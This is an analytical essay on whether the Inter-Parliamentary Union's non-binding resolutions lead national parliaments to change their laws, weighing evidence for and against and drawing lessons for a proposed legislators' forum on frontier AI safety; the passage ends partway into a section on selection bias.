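# Do non-binding assemblies of legislators change national law? The Inter-Parliamentary Union's record and what it implies for an AI safety forum

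## What the Inter-Parliamentary Union is and what its resolutions oblige parliaments to do

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), based in Geneva, is the global organisation of national parliaments. Two legislators, Frédéric Passy of France and William Randal Cremer of Britain, created it in 1889 to promote peace through regular contact between members of parliament. Delegations from the member parliaments meet twice a year and adopt resolutions, which no parliament has to follow. Recent resolutions have covered subjects including cybercrime and illegal intercountry adoption.

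Do such resolutions lead countries to pass similar laws anyway? This matters for AI because the risks of the most capable systems cross borders, while the power to regulate them stays mostly national. A treaty would bind its parties, but treaties are slow to negotiate and easy to refuse. An assembly of legislators that only makes recommendations would be much easier to set up. The IPU is the obvious precedent to examine because it has been making recommendations for 137 years.

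### Who belongs, and who does not

In November 2026, the IPU (2026) counted 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments as members. The newest is the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific island state formerly called Nauru, which joined at the October 2026 Assembly in Arusha, Tanzania. Naoero has 12,000 people and 19 legislators, according to the IPU's British group (BGIPU, 2026). Brunei's parliament joined a year earlier, the last in Asia to do so, according to the IPU (2025). Fifteen international parliamentary assemblies are associate members, which can speak but not vote.

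The entry test is mostly formal. Under the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025), a parliament qualifies if it is lawfully constituted in a sovereign state, represents that state's population and works on its territory. Members undertake to adhere to the IPU's principles, but free elections are not a condition of entry, and China's legislature belongs alongside India's and Britain's. What does put membership at risk is having no functioning parliament at all. The IPU suspended Niger in April 2025, after a military coup had left the country without a legislature. It readmitted Niger that October, once an Advisory Council was operating as a parliament. The decision followed long debate, as Mutti (2025), in *Statement on the Decisions of the 151st Inter-Parliamentary Union Assembly*, reported to fellow southern African legislators. (Nelly Mutti was Speaker of Zambia's National Assembly and sat on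 the IPU's Executive Committee.)

The United States is the main absentee from the IPU. Members of Congress attended the founding conference in 1889, and Congress was active in the IPU for most of the following century. Its participation then weakened, and the last full bipartisan delegation went to an Assembly in 1994, according to BGIPU (2021). In October 1998 Congress passed a law, reproduced in the notes to the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, that would end American participation on 1 October 1999 unless the Secretary of State certified that the annual US contribution would be no more than $500,000. The Secretary made no such certification. The IPU received formal notice of severance in September 2000 and suspended Congress in 2003 for not paying its dues.

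The legal trigger was money, but BGIPU also points to growing American doubts in the 1990s about what multilateral bodies did for the national interest. Another common argument is that the IPU lends legitimacy to dictatorships. Bromund (2009) made that case for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *Why the United States Should Not Join the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, complaining that North Korea and Zimbabwe were members in good standing. But Bromund was arguing for staying out, a decade after the US left, so the piece is weak evidence about why Congress left. Attempts to rejoin have failed. In January 2017, Representative Barbara Lee introduced a bill to rejoin (LegiScan, *US HB327*, 2017), and a second bill, which a single Democrat sponsored in December 2022, died in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9663*, 2022).

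### How a resolution comes about

A resolution normally takes about a year. It starts in one of four standing committees. APWLD (2023), a network of women's rights organisations in Asia and the Pacific, lists their subjects as peace and security, sustainable development, democracy and human rights, and United Nations affairs. Any member parliament can propose a subject for a resolution. The committee's bureau, a steering group with three members from each of the IPU's six regional blocs, hears the proposers and makes a recommendation. The committee then picks a subject, and the Assembly puts it on the agenda of its next session. The IPU (2026) announced beforehand that the subject for Arusha would be the rights and empowerment of people living with disabilities.

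Next the Assembly appoints co-rapporteurs, usually two legislators, to write the draft. An IPU drafting guide limits the draft to two or three pages. A preamble explains the problem, and numbered operative paragraphs list specific actions for parliaments. One sample in the guide urges parliaments to ensure robust screening of people who set up or fund orphanages. The co-rapporteurs attach a short memorandum explaining their reasoning, and since October 2024 the IPU's Secretariat has added an estimate of what the resolution would cost to carry out. Over the year the committee holds an expert hearing and a debate, and parliaments can submit written comments.

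The same guide advises drafters to propose actions that parliaments can realistically take, given political and financial constraints. This is sensible, but it favours measures that many parliaments might have adopted anyway, so a later wave of similar laws is weaker evidence of a resolution's influence than it appears.

Delegates must submit amendments at least 21 days before the Assembly opens, though the IPU's forums of women and of young parliamentarians get longer. The standing committee, where each parliament has one seat, considers the amendments and settles the text, sometimes with the help of a drafting group of about eleven. The full Assembly then votes without debating the substance. At that stage, delegates can revive amendments the committee rejected or fix the drafting, but they cannot introduce new ideas.

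Votes are weighted slightly by population. Every parliament has 10 votes, and those of more populous countries get up to 13 more, so China has 23 and Naoero has 10. A resolution needs a simple majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. There is a roll call only if somebody objects, and often nobody does. In October 2025, for example, the Assembly adopted its resolution on illegal intercountry adoption by consensus, Mutti reported.

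Any parliament can seek a faster response to a recent major event by requesting an emergency item. An item needs two thirds of the votes cast, and each Assembly can take only one. In October 2025 delegates chose an item on organised crime, cybercrime and hybrid threats over one on the military takeover in Madagascar. The IPU's leadership issued a statement on Madagascar instead.

Adopting an IPU resolution does not bind the national parliaments whose members voted for it. Each parliament sends a delegation of at most eight legislators, or ten if the country has 100 million people or more, with one extra allowed if the delegation includes somebody under 40. A delegation may split its votes when its members disagree. A resolution can pass unanimously even if most members of every national parliament have never looked at it.

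### What members owe afterwards

Under Article 12 of the Statutes, the Assembly can only make "recommendations expressing the views of the Organization". Articles 6 and 7 do give members some duties, however. Each parliament must submit IPU resolutions to its own chamber "in the most appropriate form", communicate them to its government, encourage their implementation, and tell the Secretariat what it did and what resulted. The head of each delegation should also file a report at home soon after every Assembly and send a copy to the IPU's Secretary General.

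These duties are procedural. A parliament could circulate the text, send a letter to the foreign ministry, fill in the IPU's questionnaire and remain in good standing without holding a vote. The one duty with some substance is to "stimulate" implementation, but the Statutes set no standard for how much is enough. Article 6 directs members to make the arrangements needed to implement IPU decisions, but it also leaves each parliament the sovereign right to organise its participation as it likes.

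Parliaments differ considerably in how they follow up on IPU Assemblies. In Germany, the Bundestag receives a written report after each Assembly, publishes it online and refers it to the relevant committees. The foreign office also receives the results. Rwanda's parliament debated its delegation's report in plenary. The IPU's *Annual Members’ reporting exercise* (2024) presents both examples as good practice, so they are presumably better than average. After the 134th Assembly, Kenya's delegation tabled a report that cited Article 7 of the IPU's Statutes as the reason for doing so, according to a document of the Parliament of Kenya.

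Formally, parliaments report back every year. Since 2017, however, the Governing Council, the IPU body in which each parliament has up to three members, has used a rotation in which each parliament is due to report once every four years. The IPU asked 37 parliaments to report in 2024 and 38 in 2025. At that pace, a full round of 184 parliaments would take about five years.

The IPU does have penalties, and it is instructive to see what they are for.

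| Duty of a member parliament | What happens if it neglects the duty |
| --- | --- |
| Pay annual dues | It loses its votes once it owes two full years; at three years the Governing Council decides whether to suspend its rights |
| Send both men and women to the Assembly | After two single-sex delegations in a row it loses one delegate, and its base of 10 votes drops to 8 |
| Submit resolutions to its own chamber | Nothing |
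| Communicate them to the government | Nothing |
| Stimulate their implementation | Nothing |
| Report back to the Secretariat | The IPU prints its name in a list of parliaments that did not respond |

In 2024 that list had seven names, including Peru and Mongolia. Mild embarrassment is the strongest pressure the IPU can apply. Its strategy for 2027 to 2031 includes digital tools to make reporting easier and a new "engagement strategy" that will set expectations for members, but no sanction for ignoring a resolution.

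### Bodies that recommend, bodies that draft, bodies that legislate

An inter-parliamentary body is a standing assembly of members from several national parliaments. Many such bodies exist, and they differ in how complete their texts are when national parliaments receive them.

Most international assemblies of legislators, including the IPU and the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA), only make recommendations. AIPA's members meet to "study, discuss and suggest solutions to problems of common interest", according to *The Statutes of the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly* (2025). To turn a recommendation such as "parliaments should regulate orphanage funding" into law, a national legislator still has to work out definitions, offences, an enforcing agency and a budget.

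Some assemblies do that work in advance. The Parliamentary Forum of the Southern African Development Community writes model laws, which are complete draft statutes that national parliaments can adopt or adapt. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from across the continent, proposes treaties, which governments then negotiate and ratify. Neither a model law nor a proposed treaty binds a state until that state acts, but a model law gives national legislators a usable text to start from, and a ratified treaty legally binds its parties.

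The European Parliament is the main example of the very few international assemblies that legislate. Together with the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, it adopts regulations that apply directly in every member state without a vote in the national parliaments. It is an imperfect example of an assembly of national legislators, since voters have elected its members directly since 1979. It is also backed by a set of treaties and a court, which the IPU lacks.

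### How to tell whether a resolution did anything

IPU resolutions are soft law, the usual term for written norms, such as resolutions and declarations, that carry no legal obligation. Lawyers use "domestication" to mean turning an international text, whether or not it is binding, into national law.

Convergence is growing similarity between different countries' laws on one subject. Diffusion occurs when one jurisdiction's adoption of a law makes another more likely to adopt it. Countries can converge without diffusion, for instance if the same kind of bank fraud hits thirty of them in one year and each independently adopts the obvious remedy. A resolution might produce convergence directly, when many parliaments follow one text. It might also speed up diffusion, because delegates who meet to discuss the text hear about each other's laws. The second effect is harder to detect because the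 copied law may not look much like the resolution.

Convergence among national laws after a resolution is therefore weak evidence that the resolution caused it. It helps to check the timing of the laws, whether they share wording with the resolution, whether a documented route connects the resolution to each law, and whether parliaments not exposed to the resolution made similar changes.

To see how they can differ, suppose that in April 2030 the IPU urges parliaments to make hospitals report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and that in late 2031 Norvia, an imaginary country, passes a law requiring this. The health minister introduced the bill in early 2031, and the archives hold no earlier draft, so the law meets the timing test. It also meets the wording test, because it has the 72-hour deadline and defines a reportable attack as one that "delays urgent care", a phrase that also appears in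 the resolution.

A search of the records then shows that Norvia's delegation never tabled the resolution. The minister's memorandum does not mention the IPU and credits a statute that a neighbouring country passed in 2028. That statute contains the phrase about urgent care, and one of the IPU's co-rapporteurs came from that country. The resolution and the Norvian act look alike because both copied the older statute. Comparing parliaments does not support the claim that the IPU changed national law either. Of 60 parliaments with no such law in 2030, 40 sent delegates to the Assembly and 20 did not. By the end of 2032, 12 of the 40 and 6 of the 20 had legislated, which is 30 per cent of each group.

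Norvia's law is a real case of diffusion, but it spread from the neighbour, and the resolution deserves little or no credit for it. Someone who ran only the first two checks would have counted the law as a success for the resolution.

The checks do not carry equal weight. If a law was passed before the resolution was adopted, that alone can almost rule out a claim of influence. But drafts circulate for months before adoption, so a law passed shortly before the final vote could still owe something to the process. Shared wording suggests influence, especially when the words are unusual or the number is arbitrary. A documented route from the resolution to the law is the most persuasive evidence in a single case, although politicians sometimes cite an international text to justify a decision they had already made.

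Comparing parliaments is the best check on a whole pattern of laws, but it is also the hardest to run for the IPU because almost every parliament in the world is a member. The few non-members are too unusual, and too few, to serve as a control group. The fallback is to compare parliaments that attended an Assembly with those that did not (Mutti counts 129 members at Geneva in October 2025), or parliaments that tabled a resulting resolution with those that did not. Both comparisons probably overstate the IPU's effect, because parliaments that attend and table resolutions may well have already been keener to legislate.

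### What an AI safety forum would be

An AI safety forum modeled on the IPU would be a standing assembly of national legislators that issues non-binding recommendations on the severe risks of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. Two co-rapporteurs might draft a text urging parliaments to require that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. Delegates would amend and adopt the text, then take it back to their national parliaments, which would each decide what to do with it.

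The forum could not license a model, inspect a laboratory or fine a company. It might be a new body or a committee inside the IPU. The choice affects who would take part, since the US Congress could join a new body but would have to rejoin the IPU to vote in one of its committees.

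## The case that recommendations by legislators change national law

People who expect IPU resolutions to change national law accept that the resolutions have no legal force, but they argue that it matters who votes for them. By the time legislators adopt a resolution, a few members of each parliament have already debated the text, and they go home to the chamber that would have to pass the law. After diplomats agree on a declaration, by contrast, somebody still has to persuade parliaments to act on it.

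In 1789, before the IPU existed, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham suggested that the French and English legislatures swap a few members to reduce the "antipathies and jealousies" between the two nations. *Do international parliaments matter* (Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis, 2022) quotes the suggestion and places legislators abroad somewhere between diplomats, who speak for the state, and activists, who hold no public office. A visiting legislator usually cannot commit their own country to anything, but has a constitutional role in making its laws.

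### Why the IPU and the United Nations rely on parliaments

In its strategy for 2027 to 2031, the IPU describes the human relationships it fosters as its greatest value to members. It expects closer contact to help parliaments learn from one another and hold one another to account. Resolutions give parliaments something specific to follow up, and the IPU (2022) says a resolution could be a "blueprint for future policy-making and even legislation". The IPU (2020) also reported that almost a third of the parliaments that answered a survey credited new legislation directly to its work. But in its *Annual reporting exercise by Members* (2023), the IPU concedes that the impact of its decisions "largely hinges" on what parliaments do with them.

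The United Nations has a more practical reason to value parliaments, because only its member states can carry out the agreements it produces. The states are responsible for about 80 per cent of the commitments in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. In a report by its Secretary-General, the United Nations (2025) therefore values parliaments for turning global agendas into "concrete deliverables at the national level". Parliaments direct public money, choose priorities for reform and draft laws. But much of the report's evidence concerns direct help to individual parliaments, such as assistance with revising criminal codes, so it supports working with parliaments more than it supports passing resolutions addressed to them.

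Similar arguments now appear about AI. The UN Development Programme's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* (2026) argues that technical experts and companies cannot shape AI governance alone, and that parliaments are where democratic debate and public accountability meet. IPU Secretary General Martin Chungong told legislators in Abu Dhabi that parliaments should not be "rubber stamps for technical decisions made elsewhere" (*Speech by Mr. Martin Chungong, IPU Secretary General*, 2025).

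The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety* is more specific about frontier AI. The foundation is a British public body that supports parliaments abroad. The chapter, from Read's *A democratic approach to global AI safety* (2023), suggests that legislators consider licensing frontier developers, requiring independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and making companies spend a significant share of their research budgets on safety and ethics. It also acknowledges that only countries with advanced AI industries will have some of these powers.

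Most of this is an argument that parliaments ought to be involved. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that sending eight legislators to Geneva changes what the several hundred others enact. Supporters of this view also need to explain how it would.

### How a resolution could reach the statute book

Many of the examples below come from a follow-up report by the IPU (2018) on what parliaments had done in response to its work over the previous two years. Parliaments supplied many of the entries, and both they and the IPU had an interest in linking parliaments' actions to the IPU's work, so the entries are better evidence of how the IPU might influence parliaments than of how often it does.

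**Delegates can act on recommendations in their own parliaments.** Andorran legislators attended parliamentary meetings held alongside UN climate conferences. In 2018, they proposed amendments to an energy transition bill in their own parliament that, according to the IPU, reflected its recommendations. If attending leads legislators to act in this way, those who attend should sponsor more bills and amendments on the subject than similar colleagues who did not, and more than they did before attending.

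The IPU's influence is less clear in a Nigerian case. In May 2018 Nigeria's president signed legislation lowering the age at which people can run for office, and the sponsor of one of the bills had belonged to the IPU's Forum of Young Parliamentarians. But the campaign behind the change, Not Too Young To Run, began in Nigeria in 2016 and the IPU then supported its global version, so the idea may have spread from Nigeria to the IPU.

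**A resolution gets a subject onto the agenda.** Parliamentary time is scarce, and governments often control it. Côte d'Ivoire's parliament holds a plenary debate every October on the previous two IPU Assemblies, so their subjects are guaranteed at least some attention. In France, the head of the delegation told the relevant committee about an IPU resolution of October 2017 on the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The committee decided to send an urgent mission to Myanmar, and the mission went that December.

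A cluster of debates and hearings soon after an Assembly, mainly in parliaments whose delegates tabled the resolution, would suggest that the IPU had influenced them. The evidence would be clearer for a subject that was getting little news coverage. The Rohingya crisis was world news in late 2017, so a committee might well have acted without the IPU. The same report credits that resolution with 30 questions in Belgium's lower house, but the period it covers starts in March 2015, more than two years before the resolution existed.

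The IPU can also put a subject on the agenda by writing to parliaments directly. In July 2021, working with the presidency of a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, it sent more than 80 letters to parliaments in countries that had not ratified the treaty. Events for legislators followed. The Philippines and Gabon ratified in 2022, and the IPU presents this as a result of the campaign. The timing fits, since there had been no progress in the previous two years. Still, two ratifications are few compared with more than 80 letters, and the IPU does not describe what happened inside either parliament. The campaign also promoted a finished treaty, which most resolutions do not.

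**A bill based on an international text is easier for rival parties to support.** A member who proposes a bill as a party project invites the other side to oppose it, whereas an international text doesn't come from any party's manifesto. The political scientists Bien, Maddah and Malang observed the IPU's March 2023 Assembly in Bahrain and could not detect party positions or divisions between government and opposition in its formal meetings (*National legislators in global governance*). A delegate might therefore return with a text that members of rival parties have already supported in public.

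In December 2017 an opposition senator in the Philippines urged the Senate's leadership to support the IPU's Rohingya resolution. The IPU records her appeal but no result. Better evidence would be bills that cite an IPU text, have sponsors from both sides, and divide parliament less along party lines than other bills on the same subject. The United Nations sees a related benefit in women's caucuses, where legislators from different parties can pursue shared reforms, though a caucus can do that without an international resolution.

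**The IPU supplies arguments and wording.** The best-documented cases are Belgian. After attending the IPU's October 2016 Assembly, a member of the lower house put a written question to the government that cited an IPU recommendation to set a deadline for gender parity in parliament. In April 2017 the Belgian Senate passed a resolution on women's financial autonomy in developing countries, and its preamble cites an IPU resolution from earlier that month. Both the question and the resolution have a documented link to the IPU, but neither is a law.

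Egypt comes closer to showing that a recommendation changed a law. The IPU reports that Egypt amended its law protecting antiquities "in line with" a 2016 resolution on cultural heritage. But the IPU cites no shared wording, and people who had never read the resolution could have written such a law. The IPU's drafting guide recommends that resolutions include specific objectives or timelines where relevant, which would make copying easier to do and to detect.

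**Peers compare themselves.** At Assemblies, members attend accountability sessions where they describe what they have done about earlier resolutions, and having nothing to report is presumably uncomfortable. Comparison can also be friendly. An IPU conference in Abuja in September 2017 inspired young Ghanaian legislators to set up their own forum, and Nigerian colleagues travelled to Ghana that November to help.

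Much of this contact happens outside the formal meetings. Nearly everyone Bien and colleagues spoke to in Bahrain considered informal meetings between two delegations a core part of the Assembly. If those conversations affect national law, laws should spread between parliaments whose members have met. Chungong wants parliaments to adapt each other's practices on AI "rather than importing them wholesale".

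Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis analysed data covering several decades and many states and international organisations. They expected that more frequent opportunities for legislators to meet would make their governments' foreign policy positions more alike and would also affect how governments protect civil rights at home. The results supported the first expectation, but they found no robust association with civil rights. The evidence is therefore mixed: contact between legislators seems to affect the positions governments take abroad, but the study found no robust link to the outcome closer to domestic law.

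**Opposition members learn what to ask ministers.** *Why national parliamentarians join international organizations* (Malang 2019) describes the conventional view that national executives dominate most international organisations. Ministers therefore tend to know more about international negotiations than the legislators who are supposed to scrutinise them. An assembly gives opposition members their own access to experts and foreign colleagues. Belgium's IPU delegation went further and met the country's negotiator on a UN migration agreement four times, following successive drafts.

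UNDP makes this argument about AI. It finds that legislators lack the confidence to ask probing questions about the technology, and it wants them to be able to ask, for example, about dependence on a single supplier or which country's law governs data in the cloud. If the mechanism works, returning delegates should ask more questions than before, and more precise ones, and opposition members should change the most. Bien and colleagues propose this as a subject for research. After one IPU Assembly, an Andorran legislator submitted a written question about arrangements for receiving refugees, which is consistent with the mechanism. But a question does not change the law by itself, so a link to legislation would need a further step, such as a minister promising a bill in reply.

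### The theory of how norms spread

These mechanisms fit into a broader theory from international relations. In it, a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that successful norms pass through three stages:

1. A norm emerges when committed advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt it.
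2. Once enough states have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades". Other states adopt it more quickly, partly to gain legitimacy, to conform and to be well thought of.
3. States internalise the norm. People stop debating it, and following it becomes almost automatic.

Their main example is women's suffrage. The first stage lasted more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights in 1848 until 1930, by which time twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so over the next twenty years. Before 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so even without it.

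Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, which would be around 65 today. Which states adopt it also matters. Some are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as the countries that made land mines when campaigners sought to ban the weapons. Not every critical state has to support the norm, however. The land mine ban spread widely in 1997 although the United States refused to join. Finnemore and Sikkink call these hypotheses tentative and say that scholars cannot yet explain why tipping occurs or predict when it will.

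A parliamentary assembly could contribute to this process at several points. In the first stage, it gives norm entrepreneurs a platform, because a legislator with a cause can propose a subject, become co-rapporteur and reach delegates from well over a hundred countries. A written resolution can also clarify what the norm requires, and Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective. During a cascade, an assembly can praise countries that have acted and embarrass those that have not. Its role in internalisation is less obvious, but repeated contact and routine reporting might make a contested demand an ordinary part of parliamentary business.

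Votes for a resolution should not be counted as progress towards the tipping point. Twenty states had enfranchised women by 1930, a much greater achievement than twenty delegations voting for suffrage in Geneva would have been. The theory also implies that a recommendation on a new subject will do little by itself, because change in the early stage depends mostly on domestic campaigners. But campaigners can use the recommendation to strengthen their case at home. Finnemore and Sikkink describe advocates of minority positions using international norms in this way, as the Philippine senator tried to do.

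### What this view has to defend

The optimistic view requires that delegates have influence at home. A delegate who chairs the relevant committee can schedule a hearing, while a backbencher in a parliament that the government controls may produce only a trip report. Bien and colleagues met passionate internationalists in Bahrain but also found that many parliaments seemed to have no mechanism for dealing with IPU outcomes. Whether those outcomes had any effect often depended on how hard individual members pushed them in committee. This is compatible with the optimistic view, but it makes the choice of delegates much more important than the number of parliaments that vote yes.

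They must also believe that a text acceptable to very different parliaments still contains something worth enacting. The clauses that Chungong quotes from the IPU's 2024 resolution on AI give little reason to think so. One "urges parliaments to place a high priority on debates related to AI" and another asks them to keep their policies up to date with the technology, but a minister could agree to both without changing anything.

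A supporter can fairly reply that broad agreement on a goal is useful even when each country chooses its own means, and that a vague text can still prompt a hearing or a good question. But this reply concedes that resolutions supply little wording for national laws, and matching wording is the easiest way to show that a resolution influenced a law. An assembly of democracies could probably agree on a more demanding text on frontier AI, but China's legislators would have had no part in it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy wants democracies to set up their own dedicated mechanisms to coordinate on AI, though it also notes that Britain invited China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

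## The case that they leave national law as it was

Critics of the IPU call it a talking shop, and even Bien and colleagues, who defend it, admit that it is tempting to dismiss its Assemblies as "parliamentary tourism". Sceptics can accept that delegates debate in good faith and learn from one another, and still argue that governments decide most of what becomes law and that a recommendation from legislators gives governments no new reason to act.

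### Why governments create parliamentary bodies

About a third of the world's significant intergovernmental organisations have a parliamentary assembly, which is odd if these assemblies achieve so little. In *The rise of international parliamentary institutions*, Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues (2018) try to explain why governments keep creating them but give them hardly any power.

The study covered 73 intergovernmental organisations between 1945 and 2010. Governments rarely get a real chance to add or abolish a parliamentary body except when they revise an organisation's treaty, so the researchers counted each revision as one observation and recorded whether the organisation had such a body. Dropping cases with missing data left 217 observations from 70 organisations. The researchers analysed these with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the odds of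 a yes-or-no outcome.

One possible explanation was that governments want somebody to watch over international officials. Organisations with more powerful secretariats should then have parliamentary bodies more often, but the regression showed no significant relationship. Another possible explanation was that democracies export their own institutions. Organisations with more democratic members were more likely to have a parliamentary body, but this result was not significant with a different measure of democracy.

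The organisation's purpose mattered more. Parliamentary bodies existed in 22 of the 31 organisations that have open-ended treaties and aim to build a regional community, but in only 3 of the 42 that exist for a specific task such as defence or trade. Among organisations matched to be otherwise similar, the gap was 27 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 39). But the relationship was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13) in a regression with extra controls for the number of member states and the level of democracy worldwide.

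Rocabert and colleagues conclude that governments create these assemblies to gain legitimacy. An organisation that claims to speak for a whole region looks more democratic if it has something resembling a parliament. Governments want "the democratic image of parliaments without the constraints", and the powers they grant are consistent with this. Only the European Parliament and the East African Legislative Assembly share law-making with governments. Two others, in Central and South America, are entitled to a reply when they suggest legislation. The rest can at most advise and receive information. *The Rise of International Parliaments* (Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues, 2021), a later book by much the same team, describes these bodies as generally powerless.

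The most telling case is the Economic Community of West African States, which agreed to create a parliament in 1993, when few of its members were democracies, using the European Union as its template. The parliament first met eight years later. The treaty also provided for direct elections, but none had been held when the study came out. The Pacific Islands Forum, whose members are mostly democracies, never created a parliament, although New Zealand proposed one in 1985 and Vanuatu raised the idea again in 1995.

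This gives the sceptics some support. Governments would have reason to create parliamentary bodies whether or not they work, so the spread of these bodies is poor evidence that they do. But the researchers say their regressions show association, not causation, and they measured whether the bodies existed, not whether any national law changed. A body that governments set up for show can also outgrow that purpose, as the European Parliament did. The IPU differs from these bodies because legislators founded it themselves, so no government created it to make a treaty organisation look democratic.

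### How the IPU lost its influence

Claudia Kissling's *Inter-Parliamentary Union*, a history that runs to 2009, says the IPU's resolutions stopped having any results in actual politics after the Second World War. It adds that parliaments "very often ignore" what the IPU produces, especially in developed countries. Kissling nevertheless favours such bodies, and surveyed more than 100 of them for the Committee for a Democratic U.N., a Berlin think tank where Kissling was vice-chair. The survey concluded that they "all introduce a democratic element into regional and global governance", according to the UNPA Campaign's *International Parliamentary Institutions “help to overcome democracy deficits”*.

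The IPU had more influence before 1914, but Kissling's reasons for this help the sceptics because they suggest that even then its influence depended on access to governments. The early IPU concentrated on a single goal, peace through arbitration, and its members included law professors who could draft a treaty. Many members also represented their governments at international conferences, so someone who argued for a text in the IPU might later negotiate it for a government. After 1945 fewer people held both roles, and the IPU's contacts with governments broke down.

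Kissling's conclusion is a historian's overall judgement and does not rest on a count of laws. It is less bleak about the period from the 1970s on, when Kissling thinks the IPU partly made up for the weakness of its resolutions by following them up more zealously. It also predates the current reporting system.

Šabič (2008), in *Democracy Across Borders*, points out that inter-parliamentary bodies in general lack money and that their membership keeps changing. When a delegate loses an election, the body loses their contacts. Šabič nevertheless thinks these bodies can make global governance somewhat more democratic, but they could do that without changing any national law.

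### Delegates without a mandate

According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Summary Records of the Proceedings of the 151st IPU Assembly* (2025), 129 parliaments sent 581 legislators to the October 2025 Assembly in Geneva, or between four and five each. These legislators mostly decide for themselves what to support. Sweden's delegation is more careful than many, consulting researchers, campaigners and government agencies about the draft resolutions before each Assembly. But the full Swedish parliament gets to question the delegation when the annual report arrives in spring, after the votes.

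Delegates whose parliaments have not instructed them often seem to speak for their country. Winzen and Rocabert, in *Citizen-centred or state-centred?*, found that inter-parliamentary bodies often have rules designed to represent states, and that citizen-centred designs occur almost only in a few democratic projects of regional integration. At the Geneva Assembly, a Thai delegate used a session on the implementation of IPU resolutions to defend Thailand's conduct on its border with Cambodia. A similar focus on the state may explain why Bien and colleagues saw no party divisions in Bahrain. Perhaps the delegates had put party politics aside to represent their states and would return to it at home.

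Rocabert and colleagues also doubt that legislators make good monitors, since they have little reason to report their own country's failures. The Geneva session supports this doubt, as delegates from 20 parliaments spoke and none named a resolution that their own parliament had neglected.

Supporters of the IPU can fairly answer that a minister's signature on a treaty does not commit parliament either. Carlos Foradori, who presided over a conference of the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, told the same Assembly that about 30 countries had signed that treaty without ratifying it. But a minister who signs a treaty usually belongs to a government that can put ratification to a vote and win, while a delegate who votes for a resolution has to go home and ask for parliamentary time.

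### Governments control the bills

In most parliamentary systems, the government drafts most of the bills that pass and has a large say over when the chamber debates them. Governments also negotiate nearly all treaties. In the October 2025 debate on illegal intercountry adoption, a delegate from Mauritius said that a bill to implement the Hague Convention, the main treaty on adoption between countries, was with the attorney general. A delegate from Zimbabwe said that the cabinet had approved ratification in June and that parliament would debate it next. In both cases, the government had begun the work and could still delay it.

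In *Legislatures and Foreign Policy*, Raunio argues that parliaments are more involved in foreign affairs than ever before and disputes the idea that they are weak there. But the example Raunio cites is the US Congress, which left the IPU.

Many IPU members have much less independence than that. Kissling notes that 59 of the 153 countries with parliaments in the IPU were not electoral democracies in 2008, according to Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom. When Saudi Arabia's appointed Consultative Council sought to join in 2003, the IPU's Executive Committee conceded that the Council's legislative power was not autonomous but recommended admitting it. The IPU prefers to admit such parliaments and influence them from the inside.

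A parliament controlled by the government may still be useful for passing recommendations on to it. Algeria's parliament forwards the outcomes of each Assembly to the presidency and the foreign ministry, according to its delegate in Geneva. If the president likes an idea, it could become law quickly. But then the recommendation works by persuading the executive, which a UN agency could also do, so the argument no longer depends on the special role of legislators.

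The replies to sceptics are stronger on the question of legal force. Sceptics tend to blame its absence for the failure of resolutions, but governments neglect binding treaties too. Mauritius had ratified the Hague Convention, yet in October 2025 it was still finalising the bill to implement it. A legal obligation therefore does not guarantee that a country will write a treaty into its own law. It may still help, since the Mauritian delegates said the purpose of their bill was to bring national law into line with the Convention.

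### Texts that everyone can accept

Kissling thinks the IPU's size makes it hard for its resolutions to go further than governments have already gone. Rich and poor countries want different things, and so do government and opposition members. In the adoption debate, Sweden and Denmark wanted stronger action on irregular adoptions, but Pakistan's law provides for guardianship instead of adoption in the usual sense, and Saudi Arabia promoted its own guardianship system, under which children keep their original names. A resolution addressed to all four countries can call for transparency and help for victims, but it could hardly prescribe an adoption statute.

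The IPU does not need unanimity, and some sceptics overstate the problem when they say it drops whatever is contested to reach it. In this case the committee kept the most contested passage in the text. After the committee worked through 174 amendments from 26 delegations, the draft contained an operative paragraph that condemned the trafficking of children in war and referred to Russia and Ukraine. Russia objected in writing. The co-rapporteurs proposed mentioning the two countries only in the preamble, but the committee voted to keep the original paragraph. Russia's delegate then rejected the whole resolution, and the delegate from Belarus said his delegation could not support it.

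The full Assembly still adopted the resolution by consensus, which evidently allows considerable dissent. But the paragraph that survived was a condemnation, and a parliament can condemn something without changing a statute. Keeping a contested legal duty in a resolution would be a harder test for the IPU. In its favour, Kissling says that during the East–West security talks of the 1970s the IPU found broad agreement on questions that still divided governments.

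The IPU also produces a large quantity of text. The same Assembly produced two resolutions, a declaration on humanitarian norms, a committee motion in favour of electing a woman as UN Secretary-General, and a leadership statement on Madagascar. No committee chair in a national parliament could find time for all of this twice a year, and most of it competes with domestic business that voters care about more. A forum with a single subject would have less of this problem, as the early IPU did.

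### Why a match between resolution and law proves little

Parliaments already planning a law are the most likely to support a resolution that recommends it. This selection problem makes recommendations look more effective than they are.

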